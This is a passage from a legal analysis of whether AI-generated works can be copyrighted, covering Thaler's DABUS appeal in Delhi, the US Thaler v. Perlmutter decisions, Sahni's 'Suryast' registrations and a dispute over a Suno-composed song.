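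Nanda and Subramanian favour disclosure and cite the US Copyright Office, which requires applicants to disclose more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material and identify what a human contributed. The registration covers only the human contribution. Nanda and Subramanian argue that a similar practice in India would let the register record how a work was made without requiring the Registrar to decide whether an AI system can be an author.

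The American disclosure rule separates what copyright protects from what it does not. A remark in the Indian register would instead mainly record how Thaler's picture was made and which rule makes him its author. It would not reduce the picture's protection, since the Registrar has already accepted that a computer-generated picture can be original and have an author.

That information could still be worth money to a licensee. Suppose the calendar publisher also wants to sell in the United States, where the courts have held that an author must be human. The publisher could learn from a register entry mentioning DABUS that an exclusive licence might be worth less there. The Registrar's concern for licensees therefore supports a neutral remark, even though it was a good reason to refuse the entry Thaler originally wanted.

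The wording of a remark also needs care because a register entry counts as evidence. A remark that DABUS generated the picture could help prove that it did, although Judge Millett attributed the picture to the earlier Creativity Machine. A remark such as "computer-generated, according to the applicant" would give the public most of what it needs to know without confirming which system was used.

A general rule would also be fairer than remarks by request. If only willing applicants disclosed their use of AI, readers could not tell from an entry without a remark whether AI had been used, and applicants who disclosed it might face more challenges than those who did not. A general rule would need a threshold, because many artists now use AI for small tasks such as removing a blemish from a photograph. The Registrar recognised that the wider question might need a uniform policy or a change to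 the official forms, and declined to settle it through a single application.

### How the appeal works

Thaler met the three-month deadline for an appeal under Section 72, as the notice of 26 November shows. The deadline excludes the time needed to get a certified copy of the order. After Justice Kaurav's decision and any further appeal to a Bench, the Supreme Court can take the case if it grants special leave under the Constitution.

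Section 72, in the official text from Intellectual Property India, does not limit the appeal to questions of law. Justice Kaurav can therefore reconsider the Registrar's findings of fact, including what Thaler contributed to the picture and whether his offer on 24 June was conditional. Appeal courts often defer to whoever heard the witnesses, but that is little reason to defer here, because the Registrar decided on written material and submissions made at the hearings, and the judge can read the same technical account.

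The section does not list the orders that the court can make, but two appeals from 2026 show the range. *Fornnax Technology Private Limited versus The Registrar of Copyrights*, in the Delhi High Court, concerned drawings of parts for an industrial shredder. Rivals opposed Fornnax's applications under a rule that ends copyright in certain unregistered designs once their owner has produced more than 50 articles from them. Fornnax said it had made about 30 units of certain models. The rivals cited articles and videos suggesting more than 100 installations, and the Registrar applied the rule against Fornnax.

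On 11 February 2026, two weeks after the Registrar's order, Justice Gedela set it aside. The Registrar had not properly considered whether the rivals were entitled to object at that stage, and had accepted their material on the day of the hearing without giving Fornnax a chance to answer it. The judge expressed no view on who should win. He sent the applications back for a fresh decision, asked for a different officer to make it, and left that officer free to re-examine the facts and the law.

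In *Dr. Ashok M Bhat versus Registrar of Copyrights & Anr* (2026), the Delhi High Court made the final decision itself. The Registrar had rejected Bhat's objections to another person's application and registered the copyright. By the hearing on 21 May 2026, the applicant no longer opposed Bhat's appeal, and neither did the government's lawyer. Justice Jyoti Singh, who is also hearing Thaler's patent appeal, set aside the Registrar's order and cancelled the registration.

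Everyone in *Bhat* had agreed to the result, so it is weak evidence of how far a judge would go in a contested case. Section 50 of the Act gives firmer support. It requires the High Court to order an entry that was "wrongly omitted" from the register if an aggrieved person applies. Thaler appealed under Section 72 instead, but Section 50 shows that Parliament was willing to let the court decide what the register contains. If Justice Kaurav thinks that Thaler should have his entry, he can probably order it without sending the case back first.

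### What Thaler is asking for

Thyagarajan's report of the November hearing describes the appeal as a challenge to the ruling that an AI system cannot be an author, but does not give Thaler's grounds. The best public indication of them comes from Abbott, who wrote in September that the planned appeal would "seek to have Dr Thaler recognised as the author and producer". That is very different from Ahluwalia's statement to ThePrint in April that the case "squarely raises the question" of whether DABUS itself can be identified as an author.

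Abbott's word "producer" is puzzling, because the Act uses it for films and sound recordings, not pictures. He may have meant it loosely, or Thaler may plan to compare himself to a film producer to support his own authorship instead of DABUS's. The plan may also have changed before Thaler filed. Thaler could ask the court to recognise DABUS as the author or, failing that, himself, as he did before the Registrar.

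If Abbott's description is right, the government can reply that Thaler has already refused that correction. A judge may wonder why he needs an appeal to get something that a new form might have given him in a few months. Thaler's best answer is that he wants the entry together with the remark, which the Registrar has not promised. He may also want a High Court judgment, which would carry far more weight in later cases than an administrative order that the Registrar confined to one application.

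### Possible outcomes

A dismissal would leave Thaler roughly where he is now, free to apply again as author. The effect on other applicants would depend on the judge's reasons. If the judge held only that Thaler had insisted on an incorrect form, the judgment would hardly affect the law on AI authorship. If the judge also agreed that Thaler caused the picture to be created, people who use AI systems would have a High Court ruling that a human can be the author of a work that a machine composed.

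Even that ruling might not help them much. MLex's *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users* suggests that it may be harder to identify the human author when someone uses a commercial generator. Thaler designed, supplied and operated his system, whereas a company designs and supplies a commercial generator and its customer operates it. The judgment would be useful to that customer only if the court said which of these roles matter most.

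The court could instead send the application back. Thaler has a weaker case for this than Fornnax had, because he received the objections in writing, answered them and had three hearings. His most promising argument is that the Registrar mistook a request for a condition. He could also argue that the order did not address Section 17(b), or that it confused initiation with creative control. A judge who accepted any of these points might prefer that the Copyright Office examine a clean set of particulars before the court decides anything.

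Sending the case back would carry a risk for Thaler. If the judge followed *Fornnax* and ordered a completely fresh decision, a new officer could reconsider originality, the only contested issue that Thaler clearly won. He would do better to ask the court to send back only the entry for the author and the remark. Later applicants would get no new guidance while the Copyright Office reconsidered the file.

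The least likely result is that DABUS is entered in the register as author. The judge would have to find that DABUS caused the picture to be created and that it counts as a person, and Thaler's claim to ownership would still fail under Sections 17 to 19. If Thaler won on authorship, the picture might therefore have an author that cannot own the copyright and no way for anyone else to acquire it.

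Thaler has one possible way to record DABUS as author without claiming ownership, though the order does not discuss it. Section 45 also allows a work's publisher to apply for registration, and Thaler listed himself as the publisher. In theory he could ask for an entry that names DABUS as author, himself as publisher and nobody as owner. This would record where the picture came from, as he says he wants, but it would be useless for licensing or suing, and he would still have to persuade the court that DABUS is a person. Other applicants who followed such a precedent could have their machines credited, but they would give up their own rights.

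An entry with Thaler as author and a neutral remark about DABUS is the most practical compromise. It fits the Registrar's finding on authorship, Abbott's account of the appeal and the wording of Section 2(d)(vi). The two sides could agree on it, as the parties did in *Bhat*. Thaler would have to accept authorship unconditionally, and the government a remark that gives DABUS no legal status. The judge could then order the entry or tell Thaler to file a corrected form by a set date.

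If the government opposed the remark, the judge would have to decide a question that the Registrar deliberately left open, and might well return it to the Copyright Office. Thaler would have a weak complaint of wrong omission, because he never proposed any wording for the remark. But a ruling that neutral remarks are lawful would help later applicants more than anything else he is likely to win, because they could claim authorship of computer-generated works without appearing to have made them by hand.

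### Whether originality is still open

Thaler won on originality, and his is the only reported appeal, so the government has not separately challenged that finding. An appeal court does not normally leave an appellant worse off when the other side has not appealed. But Indian civil procedure generally lets the winning side defend the result by attacking a finding that went against it. Under that rule, the government could argue that the refusal was also correct because the picture is not original. Section 72 does not specify whether the rule applies, though a court would probably follow it.

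The reported case title names the Registrar, who made the finding, as the respondent. This is awkward for the government, because the Registrar's lawyers would have to argue that their own client had been too generous. Justice Kaurav could raise the point himself or appoint an amicus to argue it, and he would have good reason to, because both sides before the Registrar supported originality.

Whether originality matters depends on what Thaler asks for. The judge can reject DABUS as author without considering originality, and any doubts he expressed about it would then be side comments with less authority as precedent. But if Thaler wants the court to order an entry in his own name, he is asking it to register copyright in the picture, and copyright depends on originality. A judge could reasonably want to be satisfied that the picture is original before making that order, even if the government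 had not objected.

Thaler might still succeed under a narrower view of originality. If the judge held that a person must at least select the material and configure the process, Thaler would probably qualify, though someone who typed a short request into a commercial generator and accepted the first image might not. If the judge instead required human judgment about the final composition, Thaler would fail, because he says he exercised none. The picture would then have no Indian copyright for anyone to own, and correcting the form would not change that.

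## The same picture in the United States courts

Thaler lost at every stage of his American case over the same picture. No court there reached the question of whether it was original, because he had told the US Copyright Office that the picture lacked a human author in the traditional sense.

### The application and the refusals

Thaler applied in the United States years before he applied in India. The Copyright Office's Review Board dated the application to 3 November 2018, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*. Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* gives the same date, but the appeal judgment gives 19 May 2019. The earlier date is more likely, since both the office and the applicant used it, and the difference did not affect the case.

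On the form, Thaler named the "Creativity Machine", not DABUS, as the author. He listed himself as the claimant and gave "ownership of the machine" as the basis for his claim. He also asked to register the picture as a work made for hire, a category in which American law treats an employer as the author of what an employee makes on the job.

Thaler has given two governments different names for the author of one picture. The Creativity Machine, which he named on the American form, is the older, two-network system. He had already applied to patent DABUS when he filled in that form, so he could have named it instead. After he lost his appeal, he answered the judges by describing DABUS, which he said had a "neural fingerprint" better than any signature (quoted in AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again*). Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, also attributes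 the picture to DABUS.

The American result would have been the same for either machine. The name matters more in India, where Thaler says he wants an accurate record of the picture's origin. The government could fairly ask which of his two forms is right, and his company has given inconsistent accounts of how the two machines are related.

The US Copyright Office first refused the application on 12 August 2019 for lack of human authorship. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, each time confirming that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" and arguing that the human-author rule was unconstitutional and had no basis in statute or case law. The Review Board, which hears the last appeal inside the office, refused the application on 14 February 2022. It also rejected his work-made-for-hire argument, reasoning that a machine cannot enter into a binding contract (IPWatchdog, *Thaler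 Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office*, 2022).

### The district court

Thaler then sued the office and its head, Shira Perlmutter. Judge Beryl Howell ruled against him on 18 August 2023. She called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and found that requirement in both the text and the history of the law. The Copyright Act of 1909 had let a "person" secure copyright, and she saw no sign that Congress meant to change this when it replaced that law in 1976. She also reasoned that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that machines don't need that encouragement.

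Judge Howell relied on several cases about nonhuman authorship. One court had refused copyright in a garden because natural forces determined too much of its form. Another had held that a macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, the claimants said that celestial beings had dictated a book. The court protected the book only because humans had chosen the questions put to the beings, then selected and arranged the answers.

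The *Urantia* reasoning might have helped Thaler if he had presented his case differently. In the United States, he based his claim on owning, programming and using the machine. He later told the Indian Registrar that he had selected photographs and words. That selection resembles the choice of questions in *Urantia*, although it is further removed from the finished work.

In court, Thaler tried to add to his account. He said that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" and that the system operated only at his direction. Judge Howell refused to consider this because a court reviewing an official decision looks at the information the official had. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine created the picture autonomously.

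Those late statements are awkward for Thaler in Delhi. Someone who directs a system to create a picture has, in ordinary English, caused the picture to be created, which is the test in Section 2(d)(vi). Thaler could say he meant only that he built and started the system, but the Registrar relied on much the same acts to find that he caused the work.

### Seven signs of a human author

Thaler appealed to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Patricia Millett wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel of three in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), issued on 18 March. The American statute does not define "author", so she looked at what its other provisions assume about authors:

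1. **Property.** Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own something.
2. **Lifespan.** Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
3. **Heirs.** When an author dies, the right to end an earlier transfer of copyright passes to the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
4. **Signature.** A transfer of copyright needs a document signed by the owner.
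5. **Domicile.** The statute protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile (permanent home).
6. **Intention.** A joint work requires authors who intend to merge their contributions.
7. **Machines.** Wherever the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

The provision on domicile is weak evidence, because it makes an author's domicile irrelevant and so hardly shows that every author must have one. The points about property and signatures are stronger, since the rules for transferring copyright would not work if the first owner could neither own property nor sign documents.

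Judge Millett argued that the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are human. She did not claim that any one of them settled the matter. A childless writer is still an author, and so were married women in the nineteenth century, whose books had copyright protection even when the law barred them from owning the copyright. Her conclusion is therefore hard to refute by attacking one provision at a time, as Thaler did when he told AEI that machines also have lifespans because his old computers wore out within five to ten years.

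The judgment also relied on history. In 1966 the US Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument". By 1973 its practice manual required works to have a human origin. Judge Millett inferred that Congress had accepted the office's meaning when it used the word "author" again in the 1976 statute.

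Judge Millett found further support in a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study the subject. The commission compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument". It published that conclusion in 1978, two years after the statute, so the conclusion is indirect evidence of what Congress had in mind. However, she noted that nothing in the commission's earlier meetings had suggested that a computer could be an author, and that Congress did not change the authorship provisions when it amended the law in 1980.

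### Work made for hire

Thaler's best textual argument was that American law already accepts authors who are not human. If a studio's employee writes a script, the studio "is considered the author" under the statute. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, so he should count as the author of its picture.

Judge Millett's answer relied on the word "considered". In her reading, a human employee creates the work and the law instantly passes the status of author to the employer. Congress could have written that employers "are" the authors but chose not to. The statute also protects only "original works of authorship", and she held that this phrase requires a human creator, even one hired by someone else, so an employer cannot take over authorship of a picture made by a machine.

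Abbott (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, points out that the statute's definition of a "United States work" refers to authors that are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country, without using the word "considered". This undercuts Judge Millett's statement that Congress had been careful never to use "author" by itself for non-human entities. But it does not help the Creativity Machine, which is not a legal entity. Thaler's comparison with film companies in India has the same weakness.

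### What the appeal court left open

The D.C. Circuit decided only that a machine cannot be the author under the statute. It did not rule on whether the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", also requires a human author. It also declined to say how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI.

The appeals court also did not decide whether making and using the machine made Thaler himself the author. The district court had held that he gave up this argument by not raising it with the US Copyright Office. He challenged that finding on appeal in a single sentence, which the judges considered too little to preserve the argument.

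One passage in Judge Millett's opinion suggests that Thaler might have had a chance. She wrote that the rule requires only a human author, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". A Wolters Kluwer commentary on *Thaler v. Perlmutter* infers that the rule will have little practical effect, because an applicant need only name such a person. If that were correct, American law would come close to India's Section 2(d)(vi) without a similar clause.

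The US Copyright Office takes a stricter view, concluding in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material or material whose expression a human did not sufficiently control. The office would therefore probably reject a new application in Thaler's own name, because he has often said that the machine worked autonomously. But the US courts have not ruled on such a claim from him.

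### The Supreme Court

On 12 May 2025, the full appeals court refused to rehear the case, and none of its judges asked for a vote. Abbott filed the petition to the Supreme Court on 9 October. The government at first chose not to respond, but the court asked it to, as Sauer (2025) acknowledged in a letter requesting more time. The court's request suggests at least someone there thought the petition deserved a closer look.

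The two sides described the case differently. Abbott asked whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government limited the question to "an image for which no human author had been identified". The government's version fits the record better. It also made the case less attractive to the Supreme Court, because a ruling on that question would have had little bearing on people who use AI and claim the results as their own.

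Abbott also offered a theory of ownership that didn't require Thaler to have a contract. Under the old doctrine of accession, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and Abbott argued that the owner of an AI system should likewise own its output. The comparison assumes that there is something to own, but copyright, unlike a calf, exists only where a statute grants it. Judge Howell had already rejected Thaler's property theories for that reason.

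Another argument came from the statute's definition of an "anonymous work", which is one whose copies identify no natural person as author. Crouch (2026), in *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight*, asks why Congress would need this category if every author had to be a natural person. The definition concerns what appears on the copies, so it would still cover a novel whose writer kept their name off the cover.

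Several academics, including Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig, supported the petition, warning that the human-author rule threatened American creativity and economic growth (IPWatchdog, *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works*, 2025). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeal judgment in place but does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with its reasoning.

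Abbott's last filing may matter more in Delhi than the refusal. On 9 February 2026, Abbott told the Supreme Court that Thaler had "consistently argued that he should also be recognized as the author", partly because of his indirect creative contributions. Less than five months later, Thaler declined the Indian Registrar's offer to let him claim authorship.

### Did the American rulings confuse originality with authorship?

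Abbott, a law professor and Thaler's lawyer, criticises the American decisions for merging two separate questions. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court called originality the *sine qua non*, or essential requirement, of copyright. Judge Howell used the same phrase for "human creativity". In Abbott's view, this turned a test of the work into a test of how it was made. He points out that American courts protect photographs that came about by luck, and that one appeals court thought a copyist startled by thunder might accidentally produce a protectable variation.

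The criticism fits Judge Howell's opinion better than Judge Millett's. On appeal, Judge Millett dealt only with authorship and never suggested that the picture was unoriginal. The statute protects "original works of authorship", so a work can be original and still fail the authorship requirement. The thunder example also includes a human being, since the court said that the author may adopt the accidental variation as their own.

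Singhal's view of originality as a relation between author and work gives a deeper reply, because a court would have to know who the author is before it could test whether the work is original. The petition gives some support to this view. To show that the picture was original, Abbott wrote that it "owes its origin" to Thaler and came from "the independent efforts of the author". The wording was natural, but it makes Thaler the originator, the role he wants the Delhi High Court to give DABUS.

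The Indian Registrar treated originality and authorship as separate questions, finding the picture original before turning to its author. But the Registrar could rely on Section 2(d)(vi) to supply a human author, and one of the two grounds for originality was that Thaler had chosen the inputs and configured the system. Abbott is therefore right that the questions are distinct, but the Indian order does not show that a work can be original without any human involvement.

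### Two results for one picture

| Question | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| System that Thaler named as author | Creativity Machine | DABUS |
| Special rule for computer-generated works | None | Section 2(d)(vi) |
| Can the machine be the author? | No | No, according to the Registrar; under appeal |
| Is the picture original? | Courts did not decide | Yes, according to the Registrar |
| Can Thaler be the author? | Courts did not decide, because he raised it too late | Yes, according to the Registrar, but he declined |

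ChatGPT Is Eating the World concludes that Thaler "fared much better" in India. He did, although neither country has registered the picture. His case failed in the United States because the picture had no human author, whereas in India it had one under Section 2(d)(vi), and the only problem was that the form named the wrong author.

The clause explains only part of the difference. The Indian Registrar also asked Thaler detailed questions about his role and invited him to correct the form, whereas the American judges held him to what he had first told the office. If he had named himself as the author from the start in the United States, the courts there would have had to decide whether building and running a machine can make someone an author. He might still have lost, but the decisions in the two countries would then have addressed the same question.

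### What the American judgment is worth in Delhi

An American judgment does not bind an Indian court, though the court may follow it if the reasoning is persuasive. Indian judges are used to reading American copyright cases, as *Modak* shows, but the Registrar used two only as illustrations because they arose under a different statute. Mondaq similarly notes that the US statute under which Thaler lost has no direct equivalent of Section 2(d)(vi).

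The judgment is most useful to the government on whether DABUS can be an author. The judge's points about property, signatures and lifespan have close Indian counterparts in Sections 17, 19 and 22. Her point about domicile would be even stronger in India because of the rule on unpublished works that counted against the claim in *Navigators*, though "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" is a published work.

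Other parts of her reasoning do not apply in India. The argument about the word "considered" does not fit the Indian Act, which makes a film's producer the author outright and an employer only the first owner. Her inference from Congress's inaction also fails, because India's Parliament did act, in 1994. No American court applied the words "causes the work to be created", so Justice Kaurav cannot learn from the judgment whether Thaler did enough to satisfy them.

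Thaler could also use Judge Millett's example of married women in his favour, since it shows that the law has sometimes recognised authors who could not own their copyrights. The example fairly answers the Registrar's requirement that a "person" be able to own property. But those authors were human beings whom the law had deprived of a right, so Thaler would need a further argument to extend the example to software.

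## Authorship claims by people who use AI tools

Thaler built, trained and ran DABUS himself. Most people who make pictures or songs with AI instead upload a photograph or type a few words into a program that somebody else designed. Two claims of this kind have come before Indian officials or judges, one over a picture and one over a song. In both, the Copyright Office registered the work before questions arose about its author.

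### "Suryast" and its registered co-author

Ankit Sahni is an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi. In 2020 he photographed a sunset with his phone and fed the photograph into an image program called RAGHAV (Robust Artificially Intelligent Graphics and Art Visualizer), together with a copy of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The program produced "Suryast", Hindi for "sunset", which shows the photographed scene in van Gogh's style.

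RAGHAV uses neural style transfer. The user supplies a content image, a style image and a number that sets how strongly the style applies. By Sahni's first account, the program generates a new picture that keeps the content of the first image and imitates the style of the second, rather than laying one image over the other like a filter.

According to Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork*, the program is named after Raghav Gupta, a machine learning engineer who developed it in 2019 in a funded project for Sahni, who owns it. Because Sahni owns the program but did not write it, Sahni's position is somewhere between Thaler's and an ordinary customer's.

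Sahni filed two applications in India, each for a different picture. The first named RAGHAV as the only author, and the Copyright Office rejected it. The second, for "Suryast", named Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, and the office registered it in November 2020 with Sahni as owner. He included the registration in confidential evidence to a parliamentary committee studying intellectual property, and spoke about it publicly only after the committee reported in July 2021. He has since called his registrations in several countries "legal test cases". Like Thaler, he was not trying to stop anyone from copying the picture.

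Managing IP does not report why the second application succeeded, but a human name in the author's column may have been enough for the examiner. Adding a human co-author creates another legal problem, however. Section 2(z) of the Act defines a work of joint authorship as one in which each author's contribution is "not distinct" from the others'. Sahni later told American officials that RAGHAV's contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. If so, "Suryast" was not a joint work under Indian law. The term of protection is also a problem, as it is for DABUS, because copyright in a joint work runs from the death of the last surviving author.

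### Whether India withdrew the registration

Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author* reported that a year later, on 25 November 2021, the Copyright Office sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal. In it, the office asked about RAGHAV's legal status and drew his attention to clauses (iii) and (vi) of Section 2(d).

Sahni filed a 17-page reply on 8 December. He mainly argued that the Copyright Act does not allow the Registrar to withdraw a registration after granting it. The patent and trade mark statutes let officials review their own decisions, he said, but the Copyright Act does not, so the Registrar could only ask a High Court to rectify the register under Section 50. Sahni also argued that "person" in clause (vi) can include artificial persons.

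Thaler made the same argument about "person" to the Registrar in 2026, and Sahni was by then one of his lawyers. The Indian Copyright Office lists Sahni, spelled "Sahani", first among those who appeared for Thaler.

Sahni's argument about the Registrar's powers is stronger against cancelling the registration than against correcting it. Section 49 of the Act lets the Registrar correct errors in names and other particulars. Removing RAGHAV's name and leaving Sahni's might qualify as a correction, although it is a stretch to call a name an error when the applicant entered it on purpose and the office accepted it.

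Accounts of what happened next disagree. Mishra (2026), in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, writes that the Indian office withdrew only the AI's status as co-author and left Sahni as sole author. The Canadian clinic challenging his registration in Canada says only that the Indian office "later issued a notice of withdrawal". Chawla (2023), in *Ankit Sahni's AI "Co-authored" Artwork Denied Registration by US*, found the work still in the Indian register that December, under registration number A-135120/2020, and concluded that the office had apparently taken no action.

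Chawla's account is the most reliable of these because it reproduces the entry from the Copyright Office's website. Mishra's article of 12 September 2026 cites no order and describes Thaler's application as undecided, although the Registrar had rejected it twelve days earlier. Most likely, the office proposed a withdrawal, Sahni objected, and the entry stayed unchanged until at least December 2023.

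If the register still names RAGHAV, the entry is hard to reconcile with the Registrar's order in Thaler's case. The Registrar wrote there that the register cannot contain particulars found to be "legally incorrect", such as DABUS's name in the author's column. The Registrar did not mention "Suryast" in the order, although the lawyer who had obtained that registration was arguing for Thaler. The old entry would give Thaler little help anyway. It shows little more than that an examiner once let an AI's name through, since the office published no reasons for granting the registration and began to question it within about a year.

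### The refusal in the United States

Sahni applied in the United States on 1 December 2021, six days after the Indian notice, and again named RAGHAV as his co-author. When an official asked how he had used the program, he sent a 17-page explanation. The US Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023) recounts the rest of the dispute, which ended in a final refusal on 11 December 2023.

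After the first refusal, in June 2022, Sahni asked the American office to remove the machine's name and list him as sole author, a change Thaler would decline to make in Delhi four years later. The office replied that this would not change the result, because the way the picture was made did not involve enough human authorship. The Indian Registrar took more or less the opposite position with Thaler, telling him that a change to the form could fix the problem.

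Sahni also changed his description of RAGHAV. In 2022 he presented it as an independent contributor, but by July 2023 he was calling it an "assistive software tool" that applied colours and shapes on his instructions, much as Photoshop does. The Review Board relied on the earlier description and found that the later one "inaccurately minimizes RAGHAV's role". Anyone who wants to credit a machine in the United States faces the same problem, because the Copyright Office will not count whatever applicants attribute to the machine as their own work.

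The Board treated the sunset photograph as a separate, earlier work, so it considered only what Sahni had added to produce "Suryast". He had provided three inputs: the photograph, the painting *The Starry Night* and a number for the strength of the style. In the Board's view, RAGHAV determined how to combine them. The Board considered wanting the photograph in the painting's style to be only an idea, which copyright does not protect, and picking a single number too trivial to count.

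The Board's reasoning is weak on whether Sahni controlled where the sunset, clouds and building would appear. It wrote that he did not, yet it accepted that the program is meant to keep the content of the photograph. Sahni says he framed the photograph so that the sky filled the upper two thirds, as it does in "Suryast". Much of the layout therefore came from him. The Board could disregard this only because it had set the photograph aside as an earlier work. Sahni objected to that step, comparing his photograph to the sketch a painter makes before painting. The Board's reasoning is stronger on the colours and brushwork, because Sahni had himself said elsewhere that RAGHAV chose them.

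The Board did not consider whether building or training a system could make someone an author of its output, because Sahni did not claim to have developed RAGHAV. Its decision therefore does not directly address someone in Thaler's position. The US Copyright Office does register some works containing AI-generated material. By December 2023, it had granted about 100 such applications that year, where the claim left out the AI's contribution.

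### The Canadian challenge

Canada registered "Suryast" on 1 December 2021, with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors. According to the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, the copyright office's online system issues certificates instantly and nobody checks the details. The certificate therefore doesn't show that Canadian officials accept AI authors. CIPPIC complained to the office several times, and the office told it to go to court.

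CIPPIC's *Application* (2024), filed on 8 July, asks the Federal Court to declare that the picture has no copyright or, failing that, that Sahni is its sole author. It also asks the court to rectify the register. CIPPIC argues that originality in Canada requires skill and judgment, which are human faculties, and that Sahni's own contribution, selecting inputs, was trivial.

This case is especially relevant to Indian lawyers because the Supreme Court of India took the principle of skill and judgment in *Modak* from the Canadian decision in *CCH*. A Canadian ruling would not bind Justice Kaurav, but it would show how a Canadian court applies that principle to a picture made with an AI tool.

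Sahni responds that he and RAGHAV both exercised skill and judgment. His *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent* points out that artists have long left part of their work to chance. Someone who squeezes dye onto a spinning T-shirt cannot predict the pattern, and Jackson Pollock did not decide where every splash of paint would fall. These examples show that people can be authors without full control, which supports Sahni's claim to be the author of "Suryast". They also weaken his case for sharing the credit with RAGHAV, because nobody credits the disk that spins the T-shirt as a co-author of the design.

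Ankit Sahni has the same difficulty with joint authorship in Canada as in India, because the Canadian statute also requires contributions that are not distinct. According to Chawla, he has described his own creativity as inseparable from the contribution of his AI tool, RAGHAV. The memorandum, however, describes RAGHAV's contributions as "distinct and independent".

The memorandum also states that whether AI may be an author "is a matter for Parliament, not the courts". The Registrar gave much the same reason for refusing Thaler, Sahni's client, so the Indian government might quote the sentence in the Delhi appeal. It would be no more than an embarrassment, because the sentence concerns another country's statute and a lawyer may argue for a client what he has disputed on his own behalf. The sentence also fits poorly with the rest of the memorandum, which asks the Canadian court to declare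 RAGHAV a co-author.

In June 2026 the Federal Court let Music Publishers Canada, a trade association, intervene in the case. The association filed its submissions on 15 July, before the court had ruled (Music Publishers Canada, 2026). It argues that only a human can be an author, but that courts should protect works made with AI tools according to how much skill and judgment the human contributed. If the court agrees, it could remove RAGHAV from the register and still have to decide whether Sahni's three inputs were enough to make him an author.

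### A song made with Suno

Unlike "Suryast", the song "Teri Yaadon Ki Chadar Odhe" has been the subject of a claim for copying, and money depends on the question of authorship. Tarun Chaudhary bought the song on 16 January 2026 from Dinesh Kumar, who had written the lyrics and used Suno, a commercial music generator, to compose the music. The purchase agreement gives the time of composition as 7:06 am on 11 November 2025. Kumar held a paid Suno licence for commercial use.

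Chaudhary and a second plaintiff sued Kuldeep Meena and others in the Delhi High Court for infringing the song. They asked for its removal from every platform, the revenue it had earned and damages of 25 million rupees. Google, which runs YouTube, was the seventh defendant. Justice Gedela issued his order, *Tarun Chaudhary & Anr. versus Kuldeep Meena & Ors* (2026), on 25 March, two weeks before he disposed of Thaler's petition about delay.

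The plaintiffs had stated in their claim that the song came from Suno, and the defendants based their case on this. Meena's lawyer pointed to Suno's terms of service, in which the company gives no warranty that its output attracts copyright. If Kumar had no copyright, he could not have sold it. Google's lawyer read out passages from the American appeal judgment in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but said only that it might be relevant, acknowledging that it dealt with output that had no human input.

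That concession was sensible because the American judges had not ruled on works with some human input and had no equivalent of Section 2(d)(vi) to apply. Suno's terms are not much better as evidence, since the company was declining to promise its customers something, as companies do when the law is uncertain. A contract can transfer any rights the company has in a song, but it cannot determine who the author is under the Act.

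Justice Gedela thought clause (vi) appeared to apply, but he was less sure that Chaudhary could claim the whole song when a machine had composed everything except the words. Chaudhary would have had an easier case if he had sued over only the lyrics, which clearly have a human author, but he claimed the whole song.

At the hearing, Chaudhary's lawyer gave the judge a certificate showing that the Copyright Office had registered the song in Chaudhary's name. Such a certificate is normally accepted as initial proof, but here it increased the judge's doubts. He described the situation as "piquant" and added the Registrar to the suit as the eighth defendant.

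He also declined, for the time being, to order an injunction, since he was not yet satisfied that Chaudhary had any copyright in the song. He gave the defendants ten days to reply to the request and listed the case for 16 April, with a date before a court official in July. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *Delhi High Court Examines Copyright Protection in AI-Generated Song Dispute* (2026) appeared on 17 April and mentions no further ruling. It reasonably treats the March order as a sign of judicial caution about AI works, but the judge made no finding on whether the song has copyright.

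Chaudhary may have a better argument than the one the order records. Indian law treats the lyrics, music and sound recording of a song as separate works. Clause (vi) covers lyrics and music but not sound recordings, whose author under clause (v) is the producer. Kumar, who paid for the licence and ran the program, fits the Act's description of a producer fairly well. The Act also defines a sound recording regardless of how the sounds are produced, and does not require it to be original. If the defendants had uploaded the recording itself, Chaudhary might be able to sue over that without proving anyone composed the music.

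The rest of his claim to ownership is stronger than Thaler's. Kumar can sign an assignment, and there is a written agreement, so the only serious question is whether Kumar had copyright in the music to begin with. The Registrar, now a party, will have difficulty staying neutral on this. In rejecting Thaler's application five months later, the Registrar wrote that works people create by deploying AI software are eligible for protection, but declined to rule on other forms of AI-assisted creation, which include Kumar's song.

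### Prompts in American and Chinese practice

Kumar instructed the program in words, as is typical. American officials and Chinese courts have reached different conclusions about how far such instructions, usually called prompts, can make someone an author.

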